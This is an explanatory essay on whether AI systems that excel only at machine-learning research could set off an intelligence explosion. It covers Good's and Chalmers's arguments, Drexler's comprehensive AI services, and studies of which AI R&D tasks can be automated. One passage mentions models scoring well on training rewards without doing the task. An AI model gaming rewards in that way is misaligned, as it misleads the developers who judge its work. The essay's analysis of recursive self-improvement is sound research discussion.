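# Could AI systems that excel only at AI research drive an intelligence explosion?

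## What the question means

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical series of AI systems in which each one builds a better successor in less time than its own makers took to build it. The process behind it is recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the work of improving AI. This doesn't require any program to rewrite itself. A company's current model might help engineers train next year's model, which then helps them train the one after.

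The question concerns a narrow AI researcher, a system that is better than the best people at machine-learning research (the study of programs that learn from examples) but weak in most other fields and unable to do physical work. Most accounts of an intelligence explosion begin with a more capable machine, one that matches or beats people at everything. Companies are already trying to build systems with the research ability described here. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher.

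### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea of an intelligence explosion its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An intelligence explosion would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

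Good assumes a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but the step to better machines requires only skill at designing machines, not at poetry, diplomacy or organic chemistry. Those other abilities matter only for his conclusion that people would fall behind in every field, which follows easily because his first machine is already ahead in all of them. If the first machine excels only at design, the same reasoning leads to a series of better and better designers. It would take a separate argument to show that those designers, or the things they design, would also beat people at chemistry.

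Earlier versions of the idea required less of the machine. The blogger lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes a 1959 paper in which Good requires only a machine "good enough" to start designing a better one, though in the next line he expects people to hand the machines all the problems of science and technology, which would take broad ability. Ten years earlier, the mathematician John von Neumann had described a threshold of complexity above which machines can build machines more complex than themselves, a process that can become explosive. Machines below the threshold can build only simpler ones. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, later restated Good's argument so that a single ability could be enough.

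### How developers build a model

In 1965, "the design of machines" could be seen as a single activity. That is less clear now because of how developers make current models.

Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he seems to have been right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes how engineers build neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, rather than writing rules for the finished system to follow.

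In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the network a very large body of text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. Researchers at this stage choose the text, the structure of the network and how fast the weights change. Testing every idea at full size would be too expensive, so they train small versions and try to judge which gains will carry over to a large one.

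Later training makes this text predictor useful. Developers show the model examples of good answers and then train it with rewards. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. Much of the researcher's work at this stage is inventing tasks and scoring rules, and noticing when the model scores well without doing the task. Earlier gains came largely from making models bigger and training them on more data, but recent gains have come increasingly from this later training and from letting finished models compute for longer before they answer.

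AI research also includes evaluation, which means testing a model on sets of problems. Researchers write the tests and interpret the scores. The scores are hard to interpret because they often overstate how useful a model will be in practice, so anyone who picks improvements by test score will often overestimate how much they help.

OpenAI describes its research as a series of steps in which people design an improvement, write evaluations for it, build software to test it at scale, catch bugs, and merge successful improvements into a core training run. Failure at any step can hold up the whole process. The tasks within these steps vary widely, and a system could excel at some and be very bad at others.

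All of this consumes computer time, and most of it goes on something other than the model that customers eventually see. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu, who work with the research group Epoch AI, estimated how much of three companies' spending on research computing went into the final training of released models. For OpenAI in 2024, it was 9.6 per cent of about $5 billion. For two much smaller Chinese companies, over roughly the following year, it was 12.3 per cent (Z.ai) and 22.6 per cent (MiniMax). The rest paid for trial runs, generated training data and models that were never released. The sample is small and the estimates have wide error bars. Chips also stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments may account for a smaller share of the actual calculations than of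 the spending. Still, the gap is large, and the sums have grown since. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for all purposes in 2026.

Experiment compute is the chips and running time used to test ideas. It has no counterpart in Good's argument, which does not include experiments. His machine designs a better machine because it is clever enough to, but a present-day designer, however clever, has to wait for training runs to finish.

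The knowledge in a finished model comes mostly from its training data and only slightly from its designers. Leading models now pass licensing exams in law and medicine, and the engineers who trained them did not have to be lawyers or doctors, though they did need some lawyers and doctors to write good answers and judge the model's. So an AI system that excels only at AI research would not automatically pass on its ignorance of other fields to the models it designs.

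### Three senses of "narrow"

People use "narrow" to describe at least three different shortcomings. A system may know little about the world, be poor at learning unfamiliar tasks regardless of what it already knows, or have no physical skills.

Something can be narrow in one of these ways but not in others. A chess program is narrow in all of them. A bright ten-year-old knows little but learns fast and can climb a tree. A language model has taken in more text than any person could read in a lifetime but has no body, and it's hard to say how broadly it can learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described leading systems as "jagged" because they excel on difficult tests but tend to struggle with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems. Psychologists make a similar distinction between crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence, which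 is the ability to solve new problems.

Physical skill should be considered separately because a task that seems to need little intelligence can still be hard for a machine. Walking and grasping feel effortless to people, who evolved to do them, but they were hard for computers long after chess was easy. This pattern is known as Moravec's paradox.

Of the shortcomings a narrow AI researcher might have, missing world knowledge looks the least harmful, provided the system still knows programming and statistics and can read a technical paper. A system without a body can still write training code, but it cannot build a chip factory or wire up a data centre, so it would depend on people or other machines for more experiment compute.

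It is much harder to see how a system that learns poorly could excel at AI research. Researchers work on problems that nobody has solved yet, and new kinds of networks come without instructions. A system that could only repeat familiar methods would be a useful assistant, but it would not be better than the best human researchers. So the narrow AI researcher, if it is possible at all, has to learn well at least within machine learning. It is not obvious whether it could learn quickly there and slowly everywhere else, and much depends on the answer.

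If the system cannot learn medicine itself but can quickly train another model that does, it still has a way to acquire medical skill, and for many purposes that is as good as learning medicine directly.

### Does "general" name anything definite?

People usually contrast narrow AI with general intelligence, which is competence across most mental tasks, including learning unfamiliar ones. They often picture all minds on one line, with narrow programs at the bottom, human-level general AI in the middle and superintelligence at the top.

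The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think no sharp line separates narrow from general intelligence, because every intelligence is narrow in some ways and general in others. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) treats intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are a great many possible goals and environments, so giving a system a single score requires choosing which ones to include and how much each counts. These choices are arbitrary, and equally reasonable ones could give the same system quite different scores. Human abilities aren't a neutral standard either, since people are helpless in the deep sea and can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, with errors that few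 people would ever make.

The phrase "intelligence explosion" is problematic because intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it can be measured as a single quantity.

The trouble is real but, I think it fair to say, survivable.

The argument needs only a quantity that someone can measure, and AI research has several. One is algorithmic efficiency, which tracks how much computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) estimate that it has improved about threefold a year over the past decade. If AI systems made that rate climb faster and faster, the result would be an explosion, whether or not one called it an explosion of intelligence. "Superior in every field" also still has a clear meaning, because a system that beats the best people at each task comes out ahead however anyone weights the tasks.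 Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that such a system is conceivable, but they think one with uneven abilities is much more likely.

Genewein and colleagues themselves take the opposite view, treating machine intelligence as a continuum. Its theoretical endpoint is Universal AI, an idealised agent that does well across all the environments a computer could simulate. They define superintelligence more practically, as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The endpoint gives the continuum some mathematical basis, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because averaging over all environments still requires choosing how much weight to give each one.

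Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) accept that people are a poor yardstick and propose another in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that humans are specialists whom evolution tuned for survival in the physical world. Their favourite example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, who loses to ordinary chess software. They say he is good at chess only by human standards, and that people seem general to themselves because they cannot see their own blind spots.

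Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both points seem right, since the first is about what a brain could do in principle and the second is about what it can do in a lifetime.

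Goldfeder and colleagues would drop generality as a goal and measure adaptability, the speed at which a system learns new tasks. Their proposed target, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. That standard is demanding, and its breadth comes close to what many people mean by "general". It also leaves part of the weighting problem unsolved, because learning speed is always measured on some chosen set of tasks, and they don't specify which tasks count as useful.

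Adaptability, meaning how fast a narrow AI researcher or the models it trains can pick up new skills, is a better measure here than a list of what the researcher can do today. The list shows its starting point, but adaptability has much more to do with the abilities it could eventually reach.

### Three questions in one

Whether a narrow AI researcher could drive an intelligence explosion is really three questions, and the answers may differ.

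To start an intelligence explosion, an AI system that excels only at AI research would have to build a better successor sooner than people would have built one without it. Being very good at writing code might not be enough if the slow part of the research is choosing experiments or waiting for them to finish.

An intelligence explosion requires a sustained series of improvements, so one good successor is not enough. Suppose the first successor is 20 per cent better than the original, the next adds 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, and so on, halving each time. The systems would never get more than about 46 per cent better than the original. For an explosion, the gains must keep their size, or shrink slowly enough for faster work to make up the difference, even while chips and data remain limited.

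If AI systems that excel only at AI research set off an intelligence explosion, it might not produce AI that is superior in every field. Successive systems could become extremely good at machine-learning research and stay mediocre at surgery or negotiation. But a good enough AI researcher might know how to build a broadly capable system, in which case only the first system in the line would be narrow. That depends on whether skill at making models learn carries over to subjects where training data are scarce, results take years to arrive, or the work is physical.

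## The argument that one narrow ability could be enough

Chalmers's 2010 paper restating Good's argument began with the usual version, a series of machines each more intelligent than its maker. He thought its most crucial assumption was a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis assumes that intelligence is a single thing that can be compared between a person and a machine, which many researchers doubt. So in the paper's third section, "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", he rebuilt the argument using specific abilities. This version is relevant to AI systems that excel only at AI research because it doesn't mention general intelligence.

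### The abilities G and H

Chalmers calls the ability that drives the process G. G is self-amplifying, meaning that whenever it increases, the ability to build systems that have it increases at least in proportion. H is any ability that people care about, such as doing science, making weapons or bringing about peace. In Good's argument, intelligence is both G and H. Chalmers suggests that G could be programming ability and H some particular kind of reasoning. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that people can create systems that program better than people do, and that those systems could create still better ones.

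Most abilities probably don't amplify themselves. A brilliant diplomat isn't especially good at producing diplomats, so there is no reason to expect diplomatic skill to explode on its own. That could happen only if diplomatic skill rose along with some other ability that does amplify itself, and whether a skill would rise in this way is a separate question for each ability.

To make this precise, Chalmers gives every system a positive number for each ability, higher for more able systems. A system's G′ is the highest G of any system it could build. For example, a programmer with a G of 10 who could write programs with a G of up to 12 has a G′ of 12. Likewise, a system's H′ is the highest H of any system it could build.

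He then defines two ways for abilities to rise together. G strictly tracks H if a system that beats another on G by some factor always beats it on H by at least that factor, so twice the G means at least twice the H. G loosely tracks H if, for any level of H, there is some level of G above which every system has more H than that. Under loose tracking, a thousandfold rise in G might bring only a hundredfold rise in H, and H might not rise at all for long stretches, as long as enough G eventually takes H past any given level.

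G is self-amplifying relative to a starting system if that system can build another with more G than it has itself, and if G strictly tracks G′ in all later systems in the sequence.

### The proof

The argument's two premises are that G is self-amplifying, with human beings as the starting point, and that G loosely tracks H in the systems people build, the systems those build, and so on. Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be systems with G and H far above human levels. Defeaters are whatever stops a system from using an ability it has, such as a war or a decision not to build anything.

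The people who start the process, A₀, can build a better system, A₁, whose G is δ times theirs, where δ is greater than 1. Strict tracking then gives A₁ at least δ times the G′ of A₀. A₀ could build something as good as A₁, so A₁ can build a system, A₂, with at least δ times the G of A₁. The same step gives A₃, and after n steps G is at least δⁿ times the human level, so it eventually passes any limit. H does too, because loose tracking guarantees that for any level of H, some level of G is enough to reach it.

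The logic is sound, so any doubt has to be about the premises. In a later reply to his commentators, Chalmers describes a parallel argument that a teacher in the audience raised at a discussion in Berkeley. A superteacher is someone who teaches better than every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers takes this as a reason to look closely at proportionality. A teacher who is 10 per cent better probably doesn't produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the capacity of the pupils' brains may set a limit anyway. AI research may well be different, since a researcher can change a network's size and structure as well as what it learns, but the proof doesn't establish that.

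### Counting the generations

Chalmers uses a hundredfold increase in G as an example of "far above human". Reaching it would take 49 generations if each is 1.1 times as able as the last, or 12 if each is 1.5 times as able. If a hundredfold gain in H requires a thousandfold gain in G, the numbers rise to 73 and 18. So G could stop amplifying itself after a dozen generations of 1.5-fold gains and still be far above human.

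Total growth is very different if each gain is half the one before, as in the earlier series of 20, 10 and 5 per cent, whose total never passed 46 per cent. Chalmers's own series starts with gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent. It is 19.9 per cent above the starting point by the fourth generation and never passes about 21 per cent.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, shows that gains can shrink with each generation and still add up without limit, provided they shrink slowly enough. One such series is 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 3.3 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, where the nth gain is 10 per cent divided by n. But growth without limit can still be too slow to count as an explosion. With that series, a hundredfold improvement would take roughly 60 billion billion generations.

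The proof also doesn't limit how long each generation takes. If every generation takes a year and adds 10 per cent, the result is ordinary compound growth, and the hundredfold gain arrives after 49 years. An intelligence explosion needs the generations to get shorter or the gains to get bigger. Chalmers gets the speed-up from a separate assumption, that later systems will run on faster hardware. In his most extreme example, a machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. He adds that physics wouldn't allow this to continue indefinitely.

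Some step in the cycle would probably stop getting shorter long before it reached physical limits. For a company training large models, the minimum cycle length is likely the time it takes to run the experiments and train the next model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of the cycle the generation time and proves that, however large each gain is, ability can't go to infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential.

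Finally, what "1.1 times as able" means depends on the scale used to measure ability. The Forethought paper illustrates this with chess ratings. Elo points, the usual measure, are a logarithm of the odds of winning, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Suppose each chess program in a line could write one rated 400 points higher than itself. Starting from 2,000 points, the ratings would go to 2,400, 2,800 and 3,200, and the ratio between neighbours would fall from 1.2 to 1.17 to 1.14, so strict tracking would fail. If the same programs were scored by odds instead, each would be ten times as strong as the one before, and strict tracking would hold.

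Chalmers accepts that if his argument succeeds on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that measure. He therefore allows only measures that fit people's intuitive sense of ability, so that a hundredfold gain really is enormous. For AI research, the least arbitrary measures are probably those of resources, such as the time or computation a researcher needs to reach a given improvement.

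### Building abilities the builder lacks

A narrow AI researcher that knows no medicine might still train a model that does, and Chalmers's argument allows for this. G need not track H itself, only H′, the ability to build systems that have H. In his example, H is happiness. Skill at design probably doesn't make the designer happy, but it is somewhat more plausible that it helps the designer build happy systems. The happy systems might be later designers in the main line or "a line of offshoots" that design nothing themselves. Similarly, the researchers in the main line could never learn medicine while each generation trained a better medical model than the last.

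The case for a narrow start relies heavily on this relaxation, which still requires that H′ have no ceiling. Loose tracking allows large gains in G to produce only small gains in H′, as long as H′ can keep rising. If a medical model can't get past a certain level without the results of trials that take years, then H′ for medicine has a ceiling however high G goes, and the premise is false for medicine. Chalmers offers as a reasonable guess that design ability will plausibly correlate more strongly with the capacity to build an ability into something than with the ability itself, but he calls the amount of correlation an open question. The designers also have to choose to build the offshoots.

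Elsewhere in the same paper he sounds less hopeful about limited systems. He writes that if people deliberately restrict AI for safety, for instance by giving it no goals of its own, any explosion involving such systems would be "correspondingly limited". The two remarks are compatible if the restriction applies to what the systems build as well as to what they can do themselves. An AI researcher that merely lacks medical knowledge might still build a system that has it, unless its owners forbid that.

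Chalmers loosens the conditions in two more ways that suit AI research. The tracking relations only need to hold within one type of system, such as a particular family of architectures. It is also enough if G and H together lead to significantly higher levels of both, even if G doesn't amplify itself alone. For example, faster coding may do little for the next model if experiments are still chosen poorly, but coding and choosing experiments well might amplify each other even if neither amplifies itself.

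He also remarks that a system with far less overall intelligence than a person could start the process, provided it could improve itself or design a better successor that could do the same. In 2010 he had only theoretical examples, such as the Gödel machine, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a self-improving program, and he did not think it obvious that any such system would exist. A narrow AI researcher would be an example. One that was worse than people at research could also qualify, since "self-amplifying" is relative to a starting point. But unless it was much faster or cheaper than human researchers, the early generations of its successors would only be catching up with them.

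### Three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers sorts the ways an explosion might fail to happen into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

Structural obstacles are reasons why no ability could amplify itself for long enough to cause an intelligence explosion. People might already be close to the highest possible level, they might be unable to build anything better than themselves, or each improvement might bring a smaller gain than the last. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near an upper limit, and he considers shrinking gains the most serious obstacle. But he suggests that small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what people design, and compares Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance.

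The comparison isn't very strong evidence for proportionality, which is about how good each product is at designing the next one. It shows that a little more ability can produce a much better product, but Turing's computer couldn't design anything.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule such a series out, because they require each system to beat its maker by at least a fixed amount. That is correct, but his argument then depends entirely on the claim that such a system can always be built. Chalmers acknowledged this. He thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on proportionality, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. The empirical question is how much better the next system gets when research ability rises by, say, 10 per cent.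 Economists have since tried to measure something close to this, which they call returns to research.

Correlation obstacles arise when one ability, G, grows explosively but the abilities people care about don't. Here, that depends on how far gains in AI research spread to other fields. Tom Reed's essay about systems that build their own successors, *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), is subtitled "Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence".

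Manifestation obstacles stop a system from doing what it is able to do. Some are circumstances, like disasters and shortages, and others are motives, like a decision by governments or the AI systems themselves to stop. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely thing to prevent an explosion, though far from certain to do so. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the American government might step in to prevent one, the consensus was that it wouldn't, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. The empirical question is whether companies and governments would let the process run, and whether it would have the chips and energy it needs.

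It is hard to say whether a shortage of chips means that an AI system lacks an ability or only the circumstances to use it. Chalmers notes that the line between the two is blurry and says that this doesn't matter much for his purposes, but it matters a good deal for present-day AI research. Suppose a system is twice as good at research as its maker but has the same compute for experiments, and so can't build a successor that is twice as good again. There is then no explosion, but the effect on the argument depends on how the shortage is classified. If it is a defeater, the argument still stands, because its conclusion holds only absent defeaters. If it is a failure of G to track G′, the main premise is false.

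### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, came to a similar conclusion by looking at how organisations develop technology. He objected to the common picture of an intelligence explosion as one powerful agent that rewrites itself. He proposed thinking instead about services, which are tasks that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document or recognising a face in a photograph. He called the end point comprehensive AI services, a collection of systems that together can do any task.

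Drexler's argument for recursive improvement has three steps. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks. So advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research. He adds that none of the tasks in AI research "requires universal competence". Developing a training algorithm, writing a benchmark and designing a chip are loosely connected jobs, and a different specialised tool could do each one.

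When he wrote, researchers already had programs that searched for better network structures and training algorithms. People still had to tell the programs where to search, and he expected that this and fundamental innovations would require human insight for some time. He thought automating even the narrow parts could greatly speed up the rest.

The collection becomes general because one of its services is developing new services. When a client asks for something no existing system can do, the development services design, train and test one that can. Drexler (2019) summed this up in a set of workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, by saying that the "C" in CAIS does the work of the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence). In Chalmers's notation, the development services have a high H′ for every H, though no single system needs a high H for more than its own job.

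The first step is the weakest. Anyone who thinks that choosing a research direction takes wide understanding will deny that bounded tools can automate that task, and the other two steps give them no reason to change their minds. Automating AI research also wouldn't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. Drexler writes that automation could raise the amount of AI progress per unit of human effort without obvious bound, but that ratio also rises sharply if human effort falls to almost nothing while progress continues at its old pace.

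### Ngo's objections

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system superhuman at nearly everything. But he expected unified systems to outcompete collections of bounded services.

One reason is that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing the reply, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on broad background knowledge. He couldn't see how to divide that between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. Engineers could divide tasks in ways they understand, but training a whole system at once already beat that approach on fairly simple tasks. He also thought that if many services need the same mental faculties, it is more efficient to put them in one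 system, particularly one that can pick up new tasks quickly.

Ngo also thought that whatever combined the services to do unfamiliar jobs would need a broad understanding of the world. He expected unified agents to overtake the services eventually, because the agents would have a more efficient internal structure and would work harder at improving themselves.

Some of these objections apply more strongly than others to a narrow start. Coordinating services for every kind of job may well take broad understanding, but coordinating AI research might take only a broad understanding of AI research. Even if unified agents eventually overtake the services, the services could have started the intelligence explosion and might have built the agents. Drexler accepts that his services would make such agents easier to build and that somebody would probably build them unless actively prevented. The objection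 about dividing tasks is more damaging. Deciding which experiment to run next looks more like writing Ngo's essay than like translating a document, because it depends on understanding the whole field.

### Drexler's later version

In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler argues that systemic recursive improvement has already begun. His examples are tools that remove routine work. Deep-learning researchers once derived by hand the formulas for adjusting each kind of network, but software now does this. Better methods of choosing training settings often make the search at least ten times more efficient than trying every combination. Researchers increasingly link such tools into automated workflows, and the tools improve as the research advances. Drexler writes that removing one bottleneck brings only a small change, while removing all of them would be a revolution.

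Drexler's essay keeps the main claim of his 2019 report, that coordinating tools is itself a task, so "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool". But it also accounts for language models that write code, use tools, help train other models and understand requests in context, which the earlier report had not built on. He calls this "a more integrated kind of generality". In a June 2025 subtitle on his site, *AI Prospects*, he fits it into his framework by saying that even being a generalist "becomes a specialized role". This preserves the framework but concedes something to Ngo, since a system that can fill the generalist's role is no longer narrow in any ordinary sense.

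### Where the two versions part

Chalmers and Drexler agree that no system in the process has to be good at everything, and that breadth can come from what the systems build. But they disagree about where the improvement happens. Chalmers places it in a single series of systems, each of which has a score and builds the next, while Drexler spreads it over many tools and the people who use them, so no particular system has to improve itself and no score is needed.

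As a result, Chalmers's and Drexler's versions would fail in different ways. Chalmers needs only a proportional gain in one ability, but his argument fails if the gains shrink too quickly. In Drexler's version, a single task that is hard to automate can limit the speed of the whole process. If tools did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster.

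Chalmers and Drexler also mean different things by a limited system. Chalmers doesn't require a system with a high G to know about anything else, so his proof covers a researcher that is ignorant of the world. Drexler limits the system's task but not its knowledge. He gives translation as an example of a bounded service, and says that deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering could improve the translations.

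## What AI research consists of

Chalmers and Drexler both reasoned about AI research without examining its individual tasks. Drexler claimed that none of those tasks requires universal competence. Whether he was right depends on what AI researchers do, and since 2024 several groups have tried to find out, mostly by asking researchers.

### Two lists of tasks

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, reported on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers, four of whom had helped build large language models at leading companies or open-source projects. He sorted their work into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Researchers move between these areas in no fixed order. For example, someone testing a new network design may get a result that makes no sense, guess at the cause, and run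 a smaller experiment to check the guess before going back to the original one.

In June 2026 Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published a far more detailed list, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. O\*NET is an American database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks, and economists use it to estimate which jobs AI is likely to affect. The occupation closest to AI researcher has 15 tasks, the first of which is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. Almost everything an AI engineer does fits that description, so the description doesn't help identify which parts of the job AI could do.

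Denain, Kwon and Ho's new list has more than 60 tasks in six categories. Envisioning's glossary entry *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Run, for example, covers watching training runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping finished models available to customers. Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task whenever they thought AI would take over its parts at very different times. They rated each task from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing; at 3, it does large chunks under close direction; and at 5, it does the task from start to finish with little or no help.

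Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective. The three researchers acknowledge a deeper problem, which is that they listed the tasks of human researchers. AI systems might not need to write a memo summarising their findings if they can share them another way, and they might make progress by methods that no human team uses. A narrow AI researcher could then skip some of the 60 tasks, but it might also face new ones that nobody has listed.

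### What the tasks require

Choosing a research direction takes little time but matters a great deal. Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed this, and one pointed out that a project on an unimportant topic stays unimportant whatever happens later. Choosing well requires a deep understanding of the field and original ideas, and the interviewees thought it among the hardest parts to automate. Planning the experiments is more routine. A researcher has to turn a general idea into specific tests and decide which to run first, using statistics and a good memory for what others have tried. The interviewees disagreed about how formulaic this is, but supervisors already hand some of it to junior colleagues.

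Researchers spend most of their hours building. They write a first working version, make it fast enough to run at scale, and debug it. One interviewee estimated that a fairly complex method takes five rounds of debugging. The work requires programming skill and, where speed matters, a close knowledge of the chips. Another interviewee described reverse-engineering the chips' design to write faster code for them. All eight interviewees expected coding and debugging to be easier for AI than the rest of the job, and they were right. Field (2026) notes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that Anthropic's engineers report writing eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI tools, though the company says this probably doesn't make them eight times as productive.

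One of Owen's interviewees doubted that automating coding would help research much, because writing the code themselves is how researchers keep track of the decisions in it and later find out what went wrong. This is a good reason for human researchers to keep writing code, but it applies less to a system that does the whole job, since the same system would write the code and plan the next experiment.

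Running experiments is barely a separate task on a small project, but it is hard work on a large one. One interviewee kept a painstaking spreadsheet of training jobs and had to consult the job scheduler's documentation. The work takes practical, local knowledge of which machines fail and how, and another interviewee said that a typical research paper would leave most of this out. A model that learned about AI research from published papers would therefore lack much of it, and wider knowledge of the world wouldn't fill the gap.

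The interviewees rated analysing results about as hard to automate as choosing a research direction. A researcher has to work out whether an unexpected result reflects a real effect, a bug or chance, often in a situation with no precedent, and a mistake can misdirect the experiments that follow. Communication came up in six interviews, mostly as informal talk within a project, with papers and documentation as an afterthought. Seven interviewees mentioned reading other people's work, usually early in a project.

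Owen's interviewees named five obstacles to automating this work: reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning, and novelty. A system could overcome all five within machine learning and still know nothing about medicine or history. The interviews therefore give some support to the idea of a narrow AI researcher, but they also show that it would need much more than coding skill.

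### Aschenbrenner's case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecasts an intelligence explosion that requires automating only one job at the start. "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research", he wrote in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He argues that the fields sceptics often expect AI to master slowly, such as robotics or biology with its laboratory work and human trials, don't matter at first because AI researchers and engineers can do their jobs entirely on computers. The main physical limit he recognises is the supply of compute for experiments.

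He also thinks the job is simpler than it looks. In his description, a researcher reads the literature, comes up with questions or ideas, implements experiments to test them, interprets the results and repeats. He said some of the biggest advances of the previous decade were "straightforward and hacky". One was to rescale the numbers inside a network to keep them in a steady range. Another was to add a layer's input back to its output, so that the layer has to learn only the change. A third corrected the formulas for how large a network should be for a given amount of training data, which he describes as fixing a bug. From this he concluded that AI could match or beat the best human researchers by the end of 2027.

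Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that much of what AI researchers do breaks down into pieces that might take a person a few hours.

Aschenbrenner's examples are simple ideas, but simple ideas can be hard to find. Adding a layer's input to its output is easy once somebody has suggested it. The researcher who suggested it had to pick that change out of a very large number of equally simple ones, most of which do nothing useful. The examples do show that great advances in AI don't always need long chains of theory, and that a system with enough compute might find some by trying many small changes. They are much weaker evidence of how good its judgement would have to be.

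In *AI Timelines and National Security*, a direct reply to Aschenbrenner, Kannegieter (2024) objected that even the "fairly straightforward" tasks require context, common sense and abstract reasoning. He also claimed that language models couldn't reason at all, but later models have made his evidence outdated. His point about data has held up better. Much of the world's expertise has never reached the internet or a book, because experts didn't bother to record it or couldn't put it into words. Owen's interviewee with the cluster problems is an example. But an AI company is unusually well placed to collect this knowledge, since the experts are its own staff.

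Aschenbrenner concedes that the last 10 per cent of a researcher's work might be particularly hard to automate, and guesses that this would delay things by a couple of years. He also describes an intern at a leading AI company who kept proposing experiments that a senior colleague said were unnecessary because he could already predict the results. Aschenbrenner uses the story to show how much an AI system could gain from studying every past experiment. It is equally good evidence that research involves more than reading, implementing and interpreting, since the intern could presumably do all three.

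### Erdil and Barnett's case

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI would take over a large share of more routine jobs before it could fully automate research. They say that fully automating research requires abstract reasoning, but also the ability to operate ordinary software through its screens, coordinate with human teams, stay coherent through long, complex projects, and handle physical equipment. They think people expect AI to automate science first because they imagine a scientist's work as forming hypotheses, proving theorems, writing code and analysing data, which reasoning models are good at.

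If AI research requires so many general abilities that a system with them could also do most office work, then an AI that excels only at AI research is close to a contradiction.

Their main evidence is a list of 14 tasks that O\*NET gives for medical scientists. They judged whether someone could do each task using only language, logic or mathematics, including coding. Six of the 14 qualified, including writing articles and applying for grants. Only one of the five most important tasks qualified, which was standardising drug dosages and manufacturing procedures. They then asked the language model GPT-4.5 to sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations into three groups: those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use but no physical presence, and those that someone has to do in person. They concluded that much research involves physical manipulation and a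 high degree of independent action.

Medical science is a poor guide to machine learning, which involves no wet lab work. Of the eight tasks that failed, three are bench work (handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples, and operating instruments such as electron microscopes) and three concern drugs, diseases and living bodies. Only the other two are also part of AI research (planning and directing studies, and developing research methods and presenting the findings). Dropping the first six raises the score for medical scientists from 6 out of 14 to 6 out of 8. The change shows how much the laboratory and biomedical tasks lowered the score, but the new figure isn't an estimate for machine learning, because the list omits tasks specific to AI research.

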